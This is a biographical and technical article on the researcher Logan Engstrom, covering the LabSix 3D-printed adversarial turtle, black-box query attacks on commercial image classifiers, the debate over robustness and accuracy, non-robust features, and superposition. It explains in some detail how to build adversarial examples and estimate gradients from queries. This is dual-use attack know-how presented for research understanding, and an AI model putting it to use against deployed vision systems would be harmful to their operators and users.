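# The career and research of Logan Engstrom

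## Education, collaborators and current position

Logan Engstrom is a machine learning researcher who did all his university study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), from his bachelor's degree to a doctorate in February 2026. He first became known for his work with LabSix, a group of MIT students who made pictures and objects that fooled image-recognition software. He then joined the lab of the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, where he and his colleagues studied why such software can be fooled. His later research has mostly been about tracing what a model does back to the examples it learned from.

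A bibliographic database lists at least 29 papers by Logan Engstrom between 2017 and 2024. Nearly all are joint work, and outsiders can seldom tell who contributed which idea. All six papers that Engstrom highlights on his homepage mark him and at least one co-author as equal contributors.

### Basic concepts

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of labels. Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect training data, often thousands or millions of correctly labeled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers mostly match those labels.

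The procedure needs a measure of error, usually a loss, L(θ, x, y), which is large when a classifier with parameters θ gives a low probability to the correct label y for the photograph x. It also needs a gradient, a list of numbers that measure how much an output changes when each input or parameter changes slightly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters shows which way to adjust each one. Training takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many thousands of times.

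An attacker can do the same calculation on the photograph, holding the parameters fixed. The gradient with respect to the pixels then shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss. The result is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker looks for a change δ that maximizes L(θ, x + δ, y) without moving any pixel value by more than a small limit ε. A model is robust to the extent that it still answers correctly when inputs are altered within such a limit.

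A simplified example shows why a tiny change to an image can be enough to mislead a classifier. Suppose the score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. If an attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score drops by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values. With weights of typical size 0.01, and a shift of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the score falls by about 15, although no single pixel looks different. Real image classifiers are not weighted sums, so this example gives only an intuition. Engstrom spent several years in Mądry's lab working on finding a better explanation.

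Data attribution means estimating how a model's behaviour would change if its training examples were different. In slides for a keynote talk, Mądry illustrated the problem with a model that is 85% confident that a picture shows a dog, and asked which training inputs affect that prediction the most. In *Machine Learning through the Lens of Data*, a doctoral thesis from the same lab, Park (2024) set a more demanding goal, called "predictive data attribution", of characterising precisely how the model behaves as a function of its training data.

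The obvious method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Write f(S) for the model's output on the dog picture after training on the set S. The effect of example i is f(S) minus f(S without i). Measuring this for each of 50,000 training photographs takes 50,000 extra training runs, and the results can still be misleading. If the set contains two nearly identical photographs of the same dog, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both changes the prediction. Engstrom and his co-authors therefore concentrated on predicting f(S), with little computation, for sets on which nobody has trained a model.

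Artists and companies now also want to know whose work went into a generated picture. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes research from the university's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) on image generators that learn from large datasets. The researchers concluded that for such models the question may often have no answer, because the connection between the picture and particular training examples has itself disappeared. They named this effect "attribution decay".

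### Degrees and fellowships

Engstrom spent four years as an undergraduate at MIT and earned an SB (bachelor of science) in computer science. His first papers date from 2017, and he wrote his master's thesis, *Understanding the landscape of adversarial robustness* (2019), under Mądry's supervision. By November 2019, MIT CSAIL's directory entry, *Logan Engstrom*, listed him as a graduate student on Mądry's project, and he stayed there for his doctorate.

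A Google PhD Fellowship funded his doctoral study. He also held a fellowship through MIT's School of Engineering, which published an undated profile of him, *Logan Engstrom*. The profile doesn't include the sponsor's name, but MathWorks, which makes the numerical computing program MATLAB, probably funded the fellowship, because half of the profile concerns his use of the company's software. The profile also mentions his plans to study "non-robust features", patterns that do predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. Engstrom and his colleagues made that idea prominent in 2019, which suggests that the profile dates from then or later.

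MIT (2026) lists his doctorate in the programme for its 28 May 2026 commencement and dates the degree February 2026. His computer science thesis is titled *Foundations for Reliable ML: Data, Algorithms, and Evaluations*. Its title lists "data" first, whereas the title of his master's thesis seven years earlier included the word "robustness".

Others in the lab had also turned to studying training data. Sung Min Park, who shared first authorship with Engstrom on a 2022 paper about predicting a model's outputs from its training set, wrote his 2024 thesis on data attribution. Khaddaj, another of Mądry's students, finished a year later with the thesis *How Data Drives ML Models Performance*.

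### Mądry's lab

Mądry worked on the theory of algorithms before he turned to machine learning. He earned his doctorate at MIT in 2011 with a thesis on fast algorithms for network problems, such as finding how much can flow from a source to a destination. He then spent a year at Microsoft Research and some years on the faculty of EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, before joining MIT's faculty in 2015. His homepage has a list of selected older papers. Nearly all of those up to 2017 are about algorithms and related theory, many of them about graphs and networks, while from 2018 most are about machine learning. One of the 2018 papers, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is about adversarial training, in which a model is trained on worst-case altered inputs so that it learns to resist them.

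CSAIL describes the group's purpose as gaining a "principled understanding of the current machine learning toolkit" and making that toolkit robust and reliable. It used the same wording in 2019 and 2025. The description is broad, and Engstrom's papers with Mądry range across adversarial examples, the construction of image benchmarks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Two of the reinforcement learning papers, both co-written with Ilyas, Santurkar and Tsipras, earned oral presentations in 2020 at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences.

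Mądry went on leave from MIT to the AI company OpenAI in 2023. News that he had left OpenAI came in May 2026, though his homepage still listed him as on leave there in August. Engstrom therefore spent at least the last two years of his doctorate with his adviser on leave. He still named Mądry as his adviser, and in 2025 the two published together on metagradients, a way of tuning choices made before training.

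### Collaborators

Andrew Ilyas is Engstrom's most frequent co-author after Mądry. He is an author of 10 of the 12 Engstrom papers on Mądry's list, and of five of the six papers Engstrom chose for his homepage, from the LabSix attacks of 2018 to the metagradient paper of 2025. Ilyas received his doctorate in February 2025, about a year before Engstrom, with Mądry and the theorist Constantinos Daskalakis as advisers.

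In his doctoral thesis, *From Data, to Models, and Back*, Ilyas (2025) set out an aim that fits much of his work with Engstrom. He wanted developers to know in advance when a model will work or fail, and to understand why. He compared this with buildings and aeroplanes, which engineers can build safely because they understand the underlying principles well.

Ilyas then held a Stein Fellowship at Stanford and is now a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He is also chief scientist of Hiddenweights, which he co-founded with Ihab Ilyas, a professor at the University of Waterloo, and Justin Levandoski, a former director of engineering at Google. The company aims to replace hand-made training data, practice environments and reward signals with ones produced by a learned system. It says its research bet is to parameterise and optimise the whole training process. This resembles the metagradient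 work, in which Andrew Ilyas and Engstrom computed how a trained model's performance depends on choices made before training began.

Engstrom's other regular collaborators during the robustness years were Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar. Tsipras is on eight of the same 12 papers and Santurkar is on seven. Tsipras came to MIT from the National Technical University of Athens and was Mądry's doctoral student when he won a 2020 Facebook fellowship, according to Facebook Research's *Dimitris Tsipras*. Tsipras, Santurkar and Engstrom were equal first authors of *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), which is about what a model may have to give up to resist attack. The three were also equal first authors, with Ilyas, of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which presented the argument about non-robust features.

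Engstrom worked with the remaining collaborators during the LabSix period. Anish Athalye, Engstrom and Ilyas shared first authorship of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), and Kevin Kwok was the fourth author. Jessy Lin worked with Athalye, Engstrom and Ilyas on attacks against classifiers whose inner workings the attacker cannot see.

### Current position and stated aims

Engstrom's doctorate, in February 2026, is the last step in his career that public records confirm. A March 2026 copy of his homepage still describes him as a "final year PhD student", but the text appears to predate the degree. His entry in CSAIL's directory, MIT CSAIL's *Logan Engstrom*, listed him as a graduate student on 4 December 2025. That is weak evidence of his status even then, because the entry for Ilyas, MIT CSAIL's *Andrew Ilyas*, had the same label and date ten months after Ilyas had finished.

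MIT's 2025 list of graduates includes Ilyas but not Engstrom, who appears in the 2026 list. It is unclear where Engstrom has worked since. He was not on Hiddenweights' team page in June 2026, although his many publications with Ilyas might suggest that he works there.

Engstrom has written little about his aims beyond short biographical notes. On his homepage he says he is excited about "basic research across machine learning", including data attribution and selection, adversarial examples, deep reinforcement learning, the science of deep learning and making machine learning systems run faster. The School of Engineering profile lists more practical interests: making machine learning "more robust and reliable" and AI "more human aligned".

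In AI safety, "alignment" usually means getting a system to pursue what people intend, and some researchers use the word mainly for much more powerful future systems. The profile does not define the phrase, but its next sentence is about adversarial examples, so the phrase may have the narrower meaning that a classifier relies on the same features of a picture that a person would. Engstrom does not appear to have made any public statement on AI risk or AI policy.

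## LabSix and the attacks on image classifiers

Engstrom's first well-known papers came from LabSix, which had no professor and described itself as an "independent, entirely student-run AI research group" of MIT undergraduates and graduate students. The name plays on Course 6, MIT's number for its electrical engineering and computer science programme, according to MIT News' *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*. The students thanked Mądry in their first blog post, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), but he was not a co-author.

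Five people wrote the group's two main papers, which both appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2018. Athalye was a doctoral student, Engstrom and Lin were undergraduates, Ilyas was finishing his bachelor's and master's degrees early, and Kwok had graduated in 2017. LabSix listed 24 news items on the first paper, which was about a plastic turtle, and eight on the second.

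### The claim about self-driving cars

The turtle experiment began as a reply to *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), in which four researchers at the University of Illinois argued that a self-driving car would seldom misread a tampered road sign. The car's camera photographs the sign from many distances and angles, and an alteration that works from one distance tends to fail from others.

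Lu and colleagues altered pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran a detector, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene, on the photographs. At 0.5 metres it found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with the strongest of three attacks. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, but this is weak evidence that the attack fails at that distance, because the detector already missed most of the unaltered signs. They left open whether anyone could make adversarial examples that work under "many or most viewing conditions". If not, they thought, such examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

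"We thought, there's no way that's true!" Ilyas told MIT News. According to the article, he, Athalye, Engstrom and Lin worked in the MIT student centre and came up with the turtle, though the turtle paper's fourth author is Kwok, not Lin. The article doesn't mention an earlier reply to the Illinois paper from OpenAI, where Athalye was also working. Quartz reported that OpenAI replied within five days. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) conceded part of the claim, showing that enlarging an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat by 0.2% was enough to restore the right label. He then made a picture that kept fooling the classifier at many sizes.

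*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) explained how to make an adversarial image that works at different magnifications. This short paper was the first version of the one LabSix later published under the same title. Athalye and Ilya Sutskever, who was then at OpenAI, tried to make a classifier mistake a picture of a cat for an oil filter at every magnification from one to five times. An attack designed for five fixed sizes worked at those sizes but failed in between. Only an attack that sampled from the whole range worked throughout. The LabSix students extended this method, called "expectation over transformation", from flat pictures to solid objects.

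### How the turtle attack works

The attacker changes only the turtle's texture, the coloured pattern on its surface. They first choose a wrong label, such as "rifle", and a range of viewing conditions. For the 3D-printed turtle, the range included every rotation, a narrow band of camera distances, plain backgrounds of different shades, lighting from half to twice the normal brightness, and camera noise. It also included random shifts in colour, because the printer reproduced colours inaccurately.

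A program then draws conditions at random from this range, renders an image of the turtle under each one and runs the classifier on the images. It uses the gradient to adjust the texture slightly so that "rifle" becomes more likely on average, then repeats the process with new conditions.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the texture x′ that maximises

E over t in T of [ log P(rifle | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

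Here x is the original texture, T is the range of viewing conditions, t is one set of conditions from that range, and t(x) is the resulting image. P is the probability that the classifier gives to "rifle", and E means the average. The second term penalises visible change. In it, d measures how much the altered turtle's colours differ from the original's in the same view, on a scale that approximates human colour vision, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts.

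Suppose there are only three views, ignoring the penalty. With one texture, the classifier gives "rifle" a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.05 from each side, for an average log-probability of about −2.0. With a second texture, it gives 0.6 in every view, for an average of about −0.5, so the method selects the second. A third texture, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05, has a higher average probability than the second, but its average log-probability is lower, at about −1.0, because the logarithm gives heavy weight to the one view in which the attack fails.

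### What the printed objects did

The students 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each object from different angles and ran them through InceptionV3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
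|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle ("rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball ("espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

On its blog, LabSix wrote that the classifier labeled the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint", a stronger claim than these counts support. When the classifier missed the target label, it often chose a related one. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver" and "holster", and the baseball was often labeled "coffee" or "bakery". The students did not choose their camera positions at random, so the percentages describe only the angles they photographed.

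Other researchers had already fooled classifiers with flat printouts and specially patterned glasses. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, describes the turtle as perhaps the first complex 3D object to keep fooling a classifier from different angles. The method also undermined proposed defences that randomly resize or shift each input, because an attacker can include those random changes in the range T.

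The attack was "white-box", meaning that the attacker needed the classifier's parameters to compute the gradient. Making it work under a wider range of conditions required larger changes to the texture, and some of the altered objects looked odd, though people could still tell what they were. In MIT CSAIL's *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, the team cautioned that there was no evidence of anyone using such objects in practice.

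The turtle did not settle the question about cars, because it fooled a classifier. Lu and colleagues had mainly been interested in detectors, which also have to find the object in a scene. Five months after their first paper, Lu, Sibai and Fabry themselves published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), which presented what they described as the first such examples.

### Attacks that use only a model's answers

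Companies rarely publish the parameters of the models they sell. LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) acknowledged that this made the turtle method hard to use against most deployed systems. The group's second paper, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), therefore dealt with "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker can only send in pictures and read the answers. Ilyas, Engstrom, Athalye and Lin wrote the paper, contributing equally.

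The attacker has to estimate the gradient from the classifier's answers. Changing one pixel at a time is too slow, because a single gradient for an image 299 pixels on a side takes 536,406 queries. Ilyas and colleagues instead changed all the pixels at once, at random, many times over. They averaged these random patterns, giving positive weight to those that raised the score for the target label and negative weight to those that lowered it. The result is a rough estimate of the gradient, which the attack uses much as it would the real one. The students adapted this technique, called natural evolution strategies, from earlier work on optimisation.

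Many services don't return a full list of probabilities. If a service gives scores only for its top labels, the attacker can start from a picture of the target, say a dog, and gradually turn it into the desired picture while keeping "dog" among the top labels. If the service gives no scores, the attacker can add random noise to the picture and count how often the service still returns the target label.

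The students tested all three cases on InceptionV3, using 1,000 pictures for the first two and 100 for the third. For each picture, they chose a wrong label at random and changed no pixel value by more than 5% of the brightness range.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
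| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

According to the paper, one commercial image service charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack would cost about $22 in the first case and about $6,500 in the third. Hiding the scores therefore made an attack much more expensive but did not prevent it.

The students also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of labels with scores whose meaning was unclear. They started with a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it to look like a group of skiers, while keeping "dog" among the labels the service returned. The service labeled the final picture "dog" with a top score of 91%, and also returned "snow" and "winter". The picture's pixel values could differ from those of the real skiing photograph by up to 10% of the brightness range, a looser limit than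 in the InceptionV3 tests. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) later estimated that the attack had taken about 20,000 queries, which it considered high. Fortune (2017) pointed out that the attack was purely digital, so it did not show that a physical object could fool the service.

News reports said that the method was up to 1,000 times as fast as earlier ones. The paper claims a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement, but the researchers did not directly compare their method with the main earlier one, which measured the size of a change differently. Engstrom told IEEE Spectrum that there had been no notable incidents so far but that the attack was "very much a real concern". He, Ilyas and Mądry later made such attacks several times faster by reusing information from earlier queries.

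### Re-testing a published defence

In July 2018 three of the students examined a defence that was supposed to work on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) had added a penalty to adversarial training whenever a picture and its adversarial version produced different logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. They reported 27.9% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255 and was aiming for a particular wrong label, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

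Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, measured 0.6% accuracy under the same limit. Their attack made the classifier output the target label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

Their main change was to run the attack for longer. The defenders' own evaluation code took 20 gradient steps by default, and raising this to 100 was enough to reduce accuracy significantly. The students then wrote a standard attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. They found that the defence sometimes made the loss bumpier around a picture, so following the gradient took longer but still led to an adversarial example. The model could easily seem robust if the attack stopped too early.

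The defence's developers accepted the result for the models they had released, but told the students privately that the 27.9% came from unreleased models. The re-test therefore refutes the claim for the public models, while outsiders have no way to check the original figure.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom had meanwhile joined Mądry's lab as a third-year undergraduate, through an MIT research programme. There he worked on a simpler way to fool a classifier, by slightly rotating and shifting the picture. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the picture's width or height. Engstrom, Brandon Tran and Tsipras were equal first authors, and Ludwig Schmidt and Mądry were the other co-authors.

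They tested classifiers on three standard image sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each picture, and counted the classifier as right only if it classified all 775 versions correctly. They compared this with weaker attacks. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy as reported in a revised version of the paper.

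| Alteration | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| One random choice | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 73% | 20% | 48% |
| Gradient-based search | 80% | 63% | 63% |
| Worst on the grid | 26% | 3% | 31% |

Gradient search works well for changing pixels, but it did worse than ten random guesses at finding rotations and shifts that fool a classifier. An attacker has only three numbers to adjust, the angle and the two shifts, and as they vary the loss has many small peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. Because random guessing works better, an attacker doesn't need access to the model's parameters.

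Other researchers had noticed in 2015 that small rotations and shifts could fool classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR10. The new paper added the comparison of attacks and some partial remedies. Adversarial training against pixel changes did not help, and on MNIST it reduced accuracy on the grid from 26% to 1%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts worked better. With a majority vote over several randomly moved copies of each picture, it raised worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR10 and 56% on ImageNet.

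These numbers all come from classifiers of 2017 and 2018, but larger models and much bigger training sets had not removed the weakness by 2024. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that shifting a test image by one pixel significantly changed how state-of-the-art models represented it in about 40% of cases. They reduced the share of images on which such a shift fooled the model to below 5% by choosing more carefully which part of the image it receives, though this lowered accuracy by about 1%.

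## Research on robustness in Mądry's lab

The turtle and the other attacks showed that classifiers were easy to fool. In Mądry's lab, Engstrom studied why they are so fragile and what a classifier loses when developers make it robust.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low average loss after an attacker has altered every example in the most harmful way allowed:

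min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the examples, and Δ is the set of allowed alterations, such as all changes that shift each pixel value by at most ε. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. Other researchers had already trained models on adversarial examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treated the task as a problem in robust optimization, the study of decisions that must work even in the worst case. Engstrom did not co-write that paper, but his later work in the lab builds on it.

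In practice the program alternates between the two problems. It takes a batch of photographs and runs several gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss, moving them back inside the limit whenever a step takes them outside it. It then takes one gradient step on the parameters to lower the loss on the altered photographs. With seven steps on the pixels, each parameter update takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

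### Robustness and accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training with the full training sets lowered accuracy on normal pictures, and lowered it more when the attacker was stronger. It improved accuracy only when training examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST's handwritten digits. Many researchers had expected adversarial training to improve accuracy on normal pictures as well as robustness, because it trains the model on the most confusing version of each example.

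To explain this, they invented a simple kind of data for which they could prove the conflict exists. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is weakly correlated with y and is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is right about 99.9% of the time, more often than one that uses x₁. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the average to −0.03y, which makes the first classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time, but the same shift cannot change the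 sign of x₁.

Under the theorem, any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on normal inputs has an accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against an attacker who can shift each feature by 2η. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on normal inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

The bound holds because the attack makes ordinary inputs from one class look like rare inputs from the other. In normal data, inputs in which x₁ is +1 but the weak features lean towards −1 come from the class −1, in the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong. Under attack, 95% of the inputs from the class +1 look like this. A classifier with a total error of 1% can label at most a fifth of such inputs +1, since a fifth of 5% is 1%. Under attack it therefore gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19%. Making its errors on other inputs would improve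 its accuracy under attack by less.

The result depends on several assumptions. The reliable feature must sometimes be wrong, and the attacker must be strong enough to reverse the weak features but not x₁. Most importantly, the data must contain no other feature that is both robust and highly accurate. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged this last assumption. Under these assumptions, even unlimited training data would not remove the conflict.

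*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, a reply from 2020, disputes that real pictures force classifiers to trade accuracy for robustness. It reports the distances between differently labelled pictures in MNIST, CIFAR10, a set of photographed house numbers and part of ImageNet. Apart from a few noisy examples, these distances were more than twice the usual attack limit in all four datasets. An attacker who stays within that limit therefore cannot make two differently labelled pictures identical, so some classifier could in principle label them all correctly under attack.

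The measurement does not show whether training can find such a classifier, or whether it would work on new pictures. The theorem applies to the toy data, but a random sample of that data would probably pass the same test if distance means the largest difference in any one feature. Two inputs with 10,000 random features almost always differ by far more than 0.12 in at least one of them.

Mądry's lab had already conceded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) described similar toy data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Adversarial training produces this classifier, but ordinary training does not.

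### Robust and non-robust features

That paper's main argument is that classifiers are fragile because they use patterns that really do predict the label. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, the definitions are:

- A feature is **useful** if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label.
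- It is **robustly useful** if E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, meaning that it still tends to agree after the worst allowed alteration.
- It is **useful but non-robust** if it is clearly useful on normal inputs but fails the robust condition for every γ ≥ 0.

In the toy data above, x₁'s agreement with the label is 0.90 on this measure, and falls to 0.84 after a shift of 0.06. The same shift takes a weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak feature is useful but non-robust. Nothing in ordinary training favors either robust or non-robust features.

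To test the idea on real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly robust features. They ran each original picture through an adversarially trained classifier and recorded the numbers in its second-to-last layer, from which the classifier computes its answer. They then took a different picture, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same numbers. They gave the adjusted picture the original picture's label. Whatever else remained from the random picture could not help predict that label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier.

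They trained new classifiers on these sets in the ordinary way and tested them on normal CIFAR10 pictures. The attack limit in the table is the maximum overall change to a picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Normal pictures | Attack limit 0.25 | Attack limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original set | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
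| Adversarial, original set | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training pictures produced a good deal of robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye had broken another team's defence by running an attack for longer, and the lab tested its own result the same way. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the accuracy by no more than two points.

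The paper's best-known experiment instead left only non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the picture under that label. They chose the wrong label at random in one version, and in another they moved every label one place along the list of classes, so that cats were labelled "deer" and dogs were labelled "frog". Nearly every picture in these sets looks mislabelled to a person.

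A new classifier trained only on the randomly relabelled pictures got 63.3% of normal CIFAR10 test pictures right, judged by their true labels. One trained on the pictures with shifted labels got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The shifted labels are the harder test, because a classifier that learned from them what cats look like to people would call every cat a deer. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise real deer.

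Non-robust features also explain why adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool another, since both have learned the same features from similar data. The lab trained five kinds of network on the shifted set, which had been made with one of them. The kinds that learned most from the set were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

Ilyas and colleagues also solved a simple case exactly, in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points with mean ±μ and covariance matrix Σ. The best ordinary classifier classifies a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. It gives a large weight to any direction in which the points vary little, even if the two classes are only slightly apart along it. An attacker can cross such a small gap with a small change to the input. Adversarial training in effect blends Σ with the identity matrix, which reduces the weight on those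 directions.

### The 2019 discussion

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to respond, and published six comments with the lab's answers in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran had both been sceptical, but each reproduced the result of the mislabelled-picture experiment. The dispute was therefore about what the result means.

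Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations had also carried faint robust features. He trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the randomly relabelled set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal pictures, so robust features may explain at least part of the 63.3%. After training on the shifted set, it reached only 6.8%, below chance. Engstrom and his co-authors replied that they had designed the shifted set to rule out robust features as the explanation.

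Nakkiran (2019) raised a more serious objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He made alterations that fooled one classifier while ten others, trained for the same task, still gave the right answer. These attacks fooled their target 99.3% of the time but a newly trained classifier only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the standard attack. A classifier trained on them with shifted labels got only 2.8% of normal pictures right, because it had learned the shifted labels. Nakkiran concluded that "whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how you find them". He also considered the original paper's definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every data distribution has such features under it.

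Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs will not be enough while models also rely on useful non-robust features. Nakkiran's examples refute the paper's title taken literally, but they do not contradict this narrower claim. On the definitions, the lab agreed that its formal framework was looser than its experiments.

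Eric Wallace of the Allen Institute for AI showed that a classifier can also learn from another classifier's ordinary mistakes, without adversarial alterations. The new classifier might just be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues answered that such copying works only if the wrong labels carry useful patterns. If a classifier associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may call a horse on grass a frog, and a second classifier trained on that label can learn the same association.

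Later researchers have largely kept both explanations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the original finding to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs whose non-robust features mislead ordinary classifiers, and on which robust classifiers do better.

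### Superposition

Two researchers at the AI company Goodfire have since proposed a cause inside the network, called superposition. Many researchers think of a network as representing each feature by a direction in the space of its internal activity. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network stores more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which it can do if most features are absent from most inputs.

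Superposition causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates those that overlap with it. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "rifle" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to "rifle" per feature, but 1.0 in total. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported that small networks became easier to attack as superposition increased, but drew no conclusion about networks used in practice.

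Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how often each feature appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where pairs of features shared a direction with opposite signs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

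Gorton and Lewis studied superposition in image classifiers from a 2020 study that Engstrom co-wrote. Because nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's activity from a small number of features. More robust classifiers had smaller reconstruction errors, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features than normal ones, about 351 compared with 126 in the last stage of the network under a strong attack.

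This evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis acknowledged that they had no way to change superposition in a real classifier and see whether its robustness changed. The smaller rebuilding error would fit the lab's account too, because a network that dropped its non-robust features during adversarial training would have fewer features to store. The two accounts may also be compatible. Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabelled-picture experiment by saying that the alterations contain overlapping pieces of useful features.

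### PPO and TRPO

In 2020 Engstrom and Ilyas were equal first authors of two papers that traced well-known results to overlooked causes. They wrote one, on reinforcement learning, partly as interns at the investment firm Two Sigma. Reinforcement learning algorithms adjust a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability, to earn more reward. The algorithms' estimates are reliable only near the current policy, so they have to change the policy in small steps.

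Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) directly limits how far the new policy's probabilities may differ from the old ones. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead uses the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one. If A is the estimated advantage of the action over the average, PPO maximises the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds the ratio within the stated range, so that moving further brings no extra benefit. Many researchers credited this clipping for PPO's better results.

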